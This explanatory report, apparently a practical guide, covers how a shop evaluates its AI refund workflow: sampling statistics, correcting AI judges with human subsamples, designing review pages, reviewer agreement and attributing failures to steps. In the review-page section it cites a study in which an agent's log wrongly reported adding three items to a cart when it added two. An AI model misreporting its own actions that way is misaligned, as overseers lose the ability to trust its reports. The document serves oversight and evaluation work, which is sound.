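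Repeating a test causes the same problem over time. If nothing changed for a year and the shop ran an independent test each month at the 5% significance level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It could require stronger evidence by dividing that level by 12. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, it would then need about 1,850 cases a month instead of 1,056.

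Repeated acceptance tests can also hide a real problem. A system with a 5% failure rate has only a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test. But if the shop drew a new sample after every failed test, the system would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) tells auditors to consult a statistician before enlarging a sample, or before continuing to test after finding too many deviations. A new sample is reasonable if the shop has fixed the policy search, because the system has changed, but the shop should still report the earlier failure.

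A reviewer can distort a failure rate, even within one sample, by using the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and a reviewer reads random cases until the first failure, then reports one divided by the number of cases read. When the first failure comes early, the estimate is very high, and over many repetitions the average estimate would be about 16%, more than three times the true rate. Husain and Shankar's advice to continue until nothing new appears is reasonable for discovering failure modes, but to measure a rate, the reviewer should fix the number of cases before starting.

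## How far can AI judges reduce the number of human reviews?

An AI judge could grade all 200,000 of the shop's monthly refund cases, but it makes mistakes, and these don't cancel out as it grades more cases. A better design is for the judge to grade every case and for people to grade a random subsample, which is used to correct the judge's error. For a plausible judge at the shop, this would cut the number of human reviews by less than a third.

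Many teams use a simpler method, which *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes as the usual practice. Experts grade a convenient set of cases, and the team checks how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is high enough, the team relies on the judge alone from then on. But one high agreement score can hide areas where the judge and the experts disagree. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

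High agreement also means little when failures are rare. If 4% of refund cases are failures, a judge that passes every case is right 96% of the time but misses every failure.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the month's cases as failures. From earlier tests, the shop knows that it catches 80% of true failures (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of correct cases (its *specificity*). The true failure rate is then:

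**(share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%**

Of the 16,000 flagged cases, 6,400 are real failures and 9,600 are false alarms. The judge misses another 1,600 failures.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's error rates. If the judge actually passes 97% of correct cases, the same flags imply a failure rate of 6.5%. If it passes only 92%, false alarms could account for every flag, and the estimate falls to zero.

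The shop has to estimate these rates from cases that people have labelled, so Lee and colleagues carry that uncertainty into the result:

**variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²**

Here θ is the corrected failure rate, p the share of cases the judge flags, N the number it grades, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. People have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ correct cases. With 50 of each, the shop's estimate is 4% plus or minus about 8 points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

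Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 50 correct cases. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more of whichever kind of case contributes most uncertainty, but the shop would need about 825 correct cases to reach a 2-point margin. It could get the same margin without a judge by having people read 369 randomly chosen cases.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. For all seven judges they tested, using the human effort for direct review would have given a more precise estimate than this correction. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise.

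### Correcting the judge with a random human sample

Kim's method uses the human grades directly to correct the judge's count. Suppose people read 500 random cases, so each case has a 1 in 400 chance of review. On average, they would find 4 failures that the judge missed and 24 false alarms. Each reviewed case stands for 400 cases, so the shop starts with the judge's 16,000 flags, adds 1,600 and subtracts 9,600, for an estimate of 8,000 failures, or 4% of all cases.

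In symbols, the estimate is:

**θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)]**

For each case i, mᵢ is the human grade predicted from the AI grade, and Yᵢ is the actual human grade, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. δᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance of review. Every case contributes its predicted grade to the estimate, and a reviewed case also contributes the prediction's error, Yᵢ − mᵢ, divided by πᵢ, as in Horvitz and Thompson's rule.

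Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because it is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are correct. The shop sets the review probabilities itself, so a poor judge can't bias the result. If the judge flagged all 200,000 cases, the sample would contain about 480 false alarms, and subtracting 480 × 400 from 200,000 would again leave 8,000.

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method introduced in 2023, takes the average AI grade over all cases and adds the average of human grade minus AI grade in the human sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had an equivalent estimator, and that the method is a special case of the doubly robust estimator.

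The basic version takes AI grades at face value, as the example with 500 reviews did, which can make the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which shrinks towards zero if the AI grades are poor predictors of the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no grades and large samples, the best choice of λ gives the most precise estimate possible. Using that λ is equivalent to predicting a 40% chance of failure for each case the shop's judge flags and 0.9% for each case it passes.

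For this judge, the methods need very different numbers of human reviews:

| Method | Human reviews for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| People alone | 369 |
| Correction for error rates, estimated from a random sample | 888 |
| Prediction-powered inference with raw AI grades | 523 |
| PPI++, or Kim's estimator with well-predicted grades | 261 |

Chen and colleagues found that the three correction methods ranked in the same order on real Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the basic version and 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction.

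PPI++ estimates λ from the human sample, and Mani and colleagues show that it can do worse than human grades alone when that sample is very small. For bell-shaped data, it does better only if the correlation between human and AI grades exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.24 with 20 human labels. Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate can also make the interval too narrow, so they choose λ on one half of the labels, calculate the estimate on the other, and then swap the halves.

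### How much does the judge save?

Kim's variance formula shows what determines the saving when every case has the same chance π of human review:

**variance ≈ (σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − ρ²)]**

Here σ² is the variance of the human grades, and ρ² is the share of that variance the AI grades explain, from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. If people reviewed all N cases, the variance of the estimate would be σ²/N. The rest is the variance added by reviewing only some of the cases, which shrinks as the judge improves.

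To match the precision of n* ordinary human reviews, the shop sets this variance equal to σ²/n* and solves for the number of reviews it needs:

**n = N(1 − ρ²) ÷ (N/n* − ρ²)**

In Kim's example, a team wants the precision of 200 human reviews. If the AI judge grades 2,000 cases and its grades explain 70% of the variance, people need to review only 65 of those cases (2,000 × 0.3 ÷ 9.3 = 64.5).

More AI grading would barely reduce the number of human reviews needed. As N grows, that number approaches a floor of n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this example, because only people can supply information about the 30% of the variance that the AI grades don't explain.

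When failures are rare, a judge has to be very accurate to explain 70% of the variance. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how to calculate ρ² from a judge's error rates. In the notation used above, ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s + c − 1)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]. The shop's judge is right in 94.4% of cases but explains only 29% of the variance. To reach 70% while catching 80% of failures, it would have to pass about 99.6% of correct cases.

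Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a judge makes mistakes at least as often as the system it grades, and is right at least half the time, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the required human labels by more than half. The shop's judge is wrong in 5.6% of cases and the workflow in 4%, so this limit applies. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, but their proof covers any judge that meets those conditions.

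A company can avoid the limit by making judging easier than the original task. If the shop gave its judge the current refund policy, the judge could mark the 34-day refusal as a mistake even though the workflow had retrieved the old policy.

Some AI judges would barely reduce the number of human reviews. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 study, found that AI judges are good at recognising correct answers but poor at identifying wrong ones. AICET, the study's research group at the National University of Singapore, reports in its summary, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, that 14 models graded feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. At the shop's failure rate, a judge that caught 25% of failures and passed 96% of correct cases would reduce human reviews by about 4%.

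The method can still be useful in practice. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extended it to search rankings, where people grade individual results but the score applies to a whole query. Three versions of a live search system were ranked using 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments, and a test on real users confirmed the order. The AI judgments alone could not separate the versions because the judge overrated them all by similar amounts.

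On a public benchmark, Divekar combined 30 human labels with 60,000 AI-graded queries. The AI grading cost $946 and reduced the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 extra human labels would have. But 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision as 60,000, so most of that spending added little precision.

### Which cases should people review?

If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of case, people can review more of those. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where the judge explains 80% of the variance in the first group and 30% in the second. The goal is again to match the precision of 200 human reviews. The best plan needs 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A poor plan needs 195, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second.

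The poor plan assigns most human reviews to the group where the judge is most reliable, so comparing the best plan with it exaggerates the best plan's advantage. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101 cases, only seven more than the best plan. In Kim's other comparisons with equal-rate sampling, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge's reliability differed greatly between groups, but was barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

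### How to validate a judge

Before using a judge, a team should check that it can recognise the failure in question. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode that requires human judgment, labelled by a trusted expert. They divide the examples into three sets:

- 10% to 20% may appear in the judge's instructions as examples.
- 40% to 45% are for testing changes while the team improves the judge.
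- 40% to 45% are for one final test.

Each of the two larger sets should ideally contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. Keeping the final set separate matters because a team that adjusts the instructions until the judge does well on certain examples will overestimate the judge's accuracy on new ones.

This is enough to reject a bad judge, but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge catches 40 of 50 failures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 67% to 89%. At a 4% failure rate, the shop would have to read about 1,250 random cases to find 50 failures, so in practice it would search for likely failures instead of sampling at random.

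A fixed rule can now detect the shop's outdated policy. For failures like this, Husain and Shankar recommend ordinary code, which may need only a few examples of each result.

The shop also needs to estimate ρ², the share of variance the judge explains, to decide how many cases people should review. A small or unrepresentative pilot study can make this estimate too high. If Kim's team planned 65 reviews for a judge they expected to explain 70% of the variance, but it explained only 50%, they would get the precision of about 126 human reviews instead of 200. The resulting estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be wider than planned. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value of ρ².

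### What if the human grades are wrong?

All these methods treat human grades as the truth. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human graders have biases too, such as giving too much weight to apparent authority. Graders can also work from the wrong information. If the shop's reviewers had the old refund policy and the judge had the new one, the judge would correctly flag the 34-day refusal, but the correction would count that flag as a false alarm. The shop would get a precise estimate of how often its reviewers would object, which can differ from how often the workflow is wrong.

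### When the judge or the cases change

Suppose the share of cases the judge flags rises from 8% to 11%. The workflow's failure rate may have doubled from 4% to 8%, or it may be unchanged and the judge may have become stricter, wrongly flagging 8% of correct cases instead of 5%. Either change would produce almost the same number of flags.

Old human grades can't show whether failures doubled or the judge became stricter. If failures had doubled, Lee and colleagues' error-rate correction would correctly report 8%, because it assumes only that the judge still makes each kind of mistake as often as before, while PPI++ with last month's human grades would report about 5.2%. But if the judge had become stricter, the error-rate correction would report a false rise to 7.8%. Having people grade a new random sample each month avoids both problems, and the shop can then use PPI++ for its greater precision.

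Changing the workflow's model can also change how well the judge works. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge graded its answers much less reliably. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put the better one 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put it ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely.

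The judge's model can also change, so a validation guide listed on SkillsMP advises teams to specify an exact model version and to validate the judge again after changing its model or instructions.

When violations rise suddenly at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues run the AI grading again on the same posts and send the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real. False alarms are their main concern because violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. As a rule of thumb, they start correcting the estimate once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured violation rate.

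### Failures the judge never flags

If neither the workflow nor the judge has the current refund policy, the judge will pass every wrong refusal like the one at 34 days. Only human reviewers can catch these errors. The estimated failure rate is still correct on average, but any one month's human sample may contain no such case.

With fewer human reviews, the shop is more likely to miss the outdated policy entirely. If the policy affects 0.5% of cases, the chance of missing it is 16% with 369 random human reviews. PPI++ requires only 261 reviews for the same margin on the failure rate, but the chance of missing the policy rises to 27%.

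A team still needs people to read 299 random cases if it also wants a 95% chance of seeing any failure mode that affects 1% of cases, including failure modes its judge can't recognise. The judge then reduces the original 369 reviews by only 70, which saves about six hours of reading a month.

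## What does a reviewer need to see to judge a case quickly and well?

With a good AI judge, the shop still has several hundred cases a month for people to read, and it allows about five minutes for each. In that time, a reviewer has to understand what happened and work out what should have happened. The trace of the 34-day refusal helps only with understanding what happened, because it doesn't include the current policy.

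### A review page for the refund

A page designed for reviewers could present the case in this order:

| Item | What the page shows | Question it answers | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The customer's message, sent 34 days after delivery | What did the customer want? | Passing a good answer to the wrong request |
| 2. Outcome | The saved refusal and the email that went out | What actually happened? | Trusting the model's account of its own actions |
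| 3. Rule in force that day | Refunds within 45 days | What should have happened? | Comparing 34 with 30 and passing the refusal |
| 4. Evidence the system had | The delivery date and the 30-day policy text | Did the decision follow from what the model received? | Blaming the model for a search error |
| 5. Steps | Search and decision open, the rest folded away | Where did the case first go wrong? | Recording a symptom, such as a misleading email |
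| 6. Raw record | A link from each item to its span | Is this page accurate? | Repeating a mistake in the page itself |

The third item shows the error. It has to come from a dated list of the shop's policies, because the workflow's own search might return the old policy again.

But showing the rule may not be enough. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82% of planted typing errors, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The shop's page should therefore put the 45-day policy right next to the 30-day text and highlight the difference.

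Reviewers need to see the original request because without it they can't tell whether the answer ignores it. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, which looked for decisions that a design document had left out. Reviewers that saw the conversation behind the document found 94.8% of the omissions, compared with 62.4% for those that saw only the document. The two groups did about equally well on defects visible in the document itself.

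The outcome shown to a reviewer should come from the database and the email system, because the agent's log can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

Folding away routine steps gives the reviewer less to read, but the software should keep the decision open, along with every step that supplied information to it. If it folded every step that ran without an error, it would hide the policy search.

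### Does a better display improve reviews?

Most tracing tools show a list of spans. According to *AgentStepper* (2026), common log viewers add search and filters but still present a run as one linear sequence. A list is manageable for the refund's six spans, but agent runs can be much longer. One record can contain the equivalent of dozens of pages, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

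Several small studies have compared purpose-built displays with plainer ones. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) tested AGDebugger, which lets developers edit a message in a failed run and continue from there. *DiLLS* (2026) organised runs into summaries at three levels of detail. *AgentGUI* (2026) and *From Watching to Steering* (2026) quizzed people about what had happened in a run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge whether an agent's answer was correct. Their new display added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

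| Study | People | Task | Plainer display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* | 6 | Describe the errors in a failed run | Equally good descriptions | Equally good descriptions |
| *DiLLS* | 12 | Find failures in a failed run within 20 minutes | 2.25 found | 3.67 found |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 145 seconds, 80% correct | 90 seconds, 93% correct |
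| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 | Answer multiple-choice questions about a run | 100 seconds, 76% correct | 44 seconds, 95% correct |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Decide whether an answer is correct | 233 seconds, 73% correct | 221 seconds, 77% correct |

The people who built each display also ran the study of it. Only the last task closely resembles the shop's reviews. In the first two tasks, people already knew that the run had failed, and in the next two, the answers were in the trace.

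The new display made little difference when people had to judge the outcome. The gap between 73% and 77% accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, they caught errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

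An earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that people can miss errors because the agent's process looks reasonable, as it does in the refund workflow. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave this explanation. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays and the checklist took longer.

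The display in *From Watching to Steering* marks failed actions in red, which wouldn't help here because no step in the refund trace failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The participants readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and were still highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. A reviewer who asks only whether the refusal looks right is running a similarly generic check, and would find the error by asking whether the model received the policy in force that day.

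### From free notes to failure modes

Husain and Shankar recommend starting with free-text notes instead of a list of criteria. For each case, the reviewer writes down the first thing that went wrong, since one early error can cause several later ones. In the refund case, the first error was the outdated policy, which led to both the wrong refusal and the misleading email.

The reviewer shouldn't yet investigate why the search returned the old policy. In their guidance collection *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise waiting to investigate causes until the team has decided which problems to fix, so that reviewers can read more cases. They also tell reviewers to record problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing feature.

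The next step is to group similar notes into failure modes and count them. At the shop, five notes might produce four groups:

| Reviewer's note | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| Search returned the 30-day policy, but 45 days applied | Superseded policy |
| Refused at 41 days under the old limit | Superseded policy |
| Counted the days from dispatch instead of delivery | Wrong start date |
| Customer said the parcel came late, and the reply ignored this | Customer's claim ignored |
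| Email doesn't explain how to dispute the refusal | No route to appeal |

The shop then writes a definition for each group, such as "the policy given to the decision step was not in force on the day of the decision". Reviewers use these definitions to grade further cases.

### Why reviewers change their criteria

The definitions usually need revision, because people discover what they want by reading examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine practitioners evaluate a model that extracted names from tweets. Two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Another hadn't considered how to treat hashtags such as "#Nike" until the model handled them inconsistently.

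This finding now shapes practical advice. *AI Evals* warns that reviewers with a detailed rubric may overlook problems it doesn't cover, and suggests reading some cases before writing one. In its example, a support agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human, but a reviewer realises only after reading several conversations that this process frustrates customers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people's standards shift as they worked. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough".

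Drift can mean that a reviewer understands the task better or has got used to the system's mistakes, and the grades alone don't show which. Suppose a customer bought something under the 30-day policy and asked for a refund after the limit rose to 45 days. The definition above assumes that the limit depends on the date of the decision, but the shop may have meant the date of purchase. Someone responsible for the policy, rather than the reviewer, should settle that.

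After any change to the grading definitions, reviewers should regrade the earlier cases it affects. To measure a failure rate, the team should settle the definitions before grading the sample. Otherwise, the rate could change only because reviewers changed how they grade.

### Pass or fail, or a scale?

*AI Evals* recommends pass or fail grades over ratings from 1 to 5. Pass or fail suits the refund decision because the customer was either entitled to the money or not. A rating of 3 could mean a wrong decision in a polite email or a right decision in a confusing one. The shop would also have to decide which ratings count as failures before it could calculate a failure rate.

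A single pass or fail grade has a similar problem when a case involves several criteria. Shankar and colleagues had participants grade each output with one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and four of the nine wanted to grade each criterion separately. One also pointed out that some criteria must always pass, while occasional failures are acceptable on others.

The shop could mark each failure mode pass or fail and record the money at stake separately. It would then know how often the workflow applies an old policy and how much this costs customers, without asking reviewers to combine the two into a score.

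Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered "Insufficient information to confirm" as an answer in one study, and later decided it was valid for several tasks. If a refund trace lacks the policy text, a reviewer who must choose pass or fail would have to guess.

### One expert or several reviewers?

*AI Evals* suggests that a small team appoint one expert, a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as good. This is quick and avoids long arguments about definitions. But if the expert consistently misreads a rule, nobody will notice, so a second person should independently grade some of the same cases.

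The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of cases on which they give the same grade. This can be misleading when nearly every case passes, because two people would often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but graded cases independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example that could describe 100 refund cases:

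| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **First reviewer fails** | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers agree on 90 cases, so observed agreement is 90%. Each passes 90% of cases, so expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Their agreement about failures is much lower than 90%, since both failed only five of the 15 cases that at least one of them failed.

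Lower raw agreement can produce a higher kappa. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two reviewers sorted 35 agent traces into real, partial and false findings of a hidden failure. They agreed on 28, or 80%. Their grades were spread more evenly across the categories, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 45%, which gives a kappa of about 0.63.

If both reviewers pass every case, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This could easily happen with a small random sample, so the shop should add some suspected failures. The resulting kappa applies to that mix of cases, not to ordinary traffic.

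High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both may be using the old refund policy.

More reviewers can also find more problems. In the *DiLLS* study, three people examined each case with each display. With the plain log, only 20% of the failures the group identified were found by all three people, and half were found by just one. On average, a single reviewer would have found about 57% of the group's total with the plain log and about 80% with the layered summaries. A second reader may be worth the extra time for a difficult case, especially if only a plain log is available.

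### Should reviewers see AI suggestions?

Some tools, such as Docent, use a language model to read traces and suggest what a person should look at. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent to examine 2,184 agent transcripts, refining the questions until they spelled out how to decide each flag. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a similar tool that can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, check its results against human-labelled examples, and let a reviewer click from the model's explanation to the messages it cites.

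These tools clearly save time compared with reading thousands of transcripts in full. It is less certain whether they help a person judge a single case faster. There appears to be no controlled study of reviewer speed with either tool, and Husain and Shankar's advice to let an agent focus a reviewer's attention comes from their experience with clients and students.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested AI suggestions in a related task. They asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme, with or without labels suggested by a model. In the main experiment, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

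Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels it would have suggested. When people could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. If researchers had used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's score would have risen from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with no change in the model. The study shows that the assisted labels were no longer an independent check on the model, but not that they were worse, because the themes were subjective.

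Showing reviewers the AI judge's verdicts would undermine the shop's correction of the judge's errors. In the earlier example, reviewers found about 24 false alarms and 4 missed failures in 500 random cases, which corrected the estimated failure rate to 4%. If they had seen the verdicts and accepted half of the judge's mistakes, they would have found only 12 false alarms and 2 missed failures. The estimate would then have been 6%, which adds 4,000 failures a month that never happened.

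Suggestions can also make agreement between reviewers look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when working alone, but 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. A high kappa is therefore weaker evidence of agreement if both reviewers saw the same suggestion. The better agreement among people who used the summaries in *DiLLS* may be inflated in the same way, since they all saw the same account of the run.

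Beck and colleagues found that participants with more negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. People who started with three bad suggestions weren't noticeably more careful afterwards.

The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% compared with 66%). If the shop requires an explanation only when a reviewer fails a case, reviewers may likewise fail fewer cases. Asking for a short note on every verdict would make the effort of passing and failing a case more equal.

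Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which developers who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes approved more of them and left fewer comments. The agents' work may have improved, or the developers may have checked it less closely. The shop could check whether its own reviewers are still careful by occasionally giving them cases with known errors.

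Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to annotate the first 30 traces unaided, which gives them a chance to form their own view of what matters. Nobody seems to have tested whether this protects their judgment once the AI's suggestions begin. It is safer to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has saved their own, then show it and let the reviewer reopen the case. The shop can use the reviewer's first verdict to measure the AI judge and the verdict after seeing the AI's to decide whether the customer should get a refund.

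## How accurately can the deciding step be found from a trace?

A reviewer who compares the 34-day refusal with the current policy and marks it wrong has detected a failure. To fix the workflow, the shop also has to find the step where the failure began, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. AI models are much better at this than they were in 2025, but on long runs they still pick the wrong step more often than the right one.

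### What is the deciding step?

The *deciding step* is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Here it is span 3, because returning the 45-day policy there would have got the customer a refund, and the classification in span 2 was already right. Changing the decision in span 4 to "approve" would also have got the customer a refund, but span 4 comes later. A better email in span 6 would not have changed the outcome.

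Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put this definition in symbols. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then:

**deciding step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0**

Which step counts as deciding depends on what reviewers assume would happen after a mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps would then go right too. Taken literally, this assumption makes the first mistake in a run the deciding step, even if the system later recovered from it. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run labelled this way, in which the system got past the labelled mistake by switching from its web agent to its file agent and failed only after it invented a file path. Barke, Goyal and colleagues instead look for the first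 failure from which the system never recovers.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each component's job into account. Suppose the shop added a step that checks every refusal against the current policy, and it let this refusal through. The first two definitions would still select the search, but Chen and colleagues would select the failed check. The shop would want to repair both, but a program scored against one definition gets no credit for the other answer.

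Some failures have no single deciding step. Suppose the search returned the 30-day policy and the order database also had the wrong delivery date, so that the request seemed to come after 60 days. Correcting only the policy would leave the request at 60 days against a limit of 45, and correcting only the date would leave it at 34 days against a limit of 30, so the customer gets the refund only if both are corrected. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels every uncorrected error that contributed to a failure. The paper adds that annotators usually can't verify that a step meets the single-step definition, because they can't regenerate the run from the corrected step.

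### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first large test of failure attribution, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 are by teams of agents that a program assembled for each question, and they average about nine steps. The other 58 are by Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 52 steps.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the deciding step in each Who&When run. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Barke and colleagues report similar times of 20 to 24 minutes for their own traces. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they sometimes disagreed about these until they discussed them.

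Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until the model saw a mistake, or by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the long runs, the best method found the right step less than 9% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step would be right in 12.1% of the long runs, and always naming the first step in 15.9% of the short ones.

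Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 3.6 agents in the short runs and 5.7 in the long ones. In its tests on the long runs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. The difference would matter less for the refund workflow, where most components act only once.

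### How much better are current methods?

Three recent methods show the progress since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards through the steps that handed over work or share a distinctive number or phrase. It then gives a model those steps and a short overview of the whole run. A person could do much the same with the refund by following the number 30 from the decision back to the search.

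*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and another to follow the map while checking it against the log. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on another model's internal activity while that other model reads a run.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
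|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, three models | 52% to 55% | 28% to 33% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 29% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45% | 33% |

Luo and colleagues, unlike Bakish and colleagues, gave their models the correct answer to each task. The highest score on the long runs was 36.2% (21 of 58), from RAFFLES, an older method that Luo and colleagues reran with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 95% interval is about 25% to 49%, so the benchmark has too few long runs to rank these methods on them.

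Better models account for part of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the whole log at once found the right step in 28.3% of all runs, but in only two of the 58 long runs. CoLFA raised the overall figure to 46.2%.

The layout of the log can matter as much as the choice of model. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the short runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, perhaps because it could already infer the structure without the grouping.

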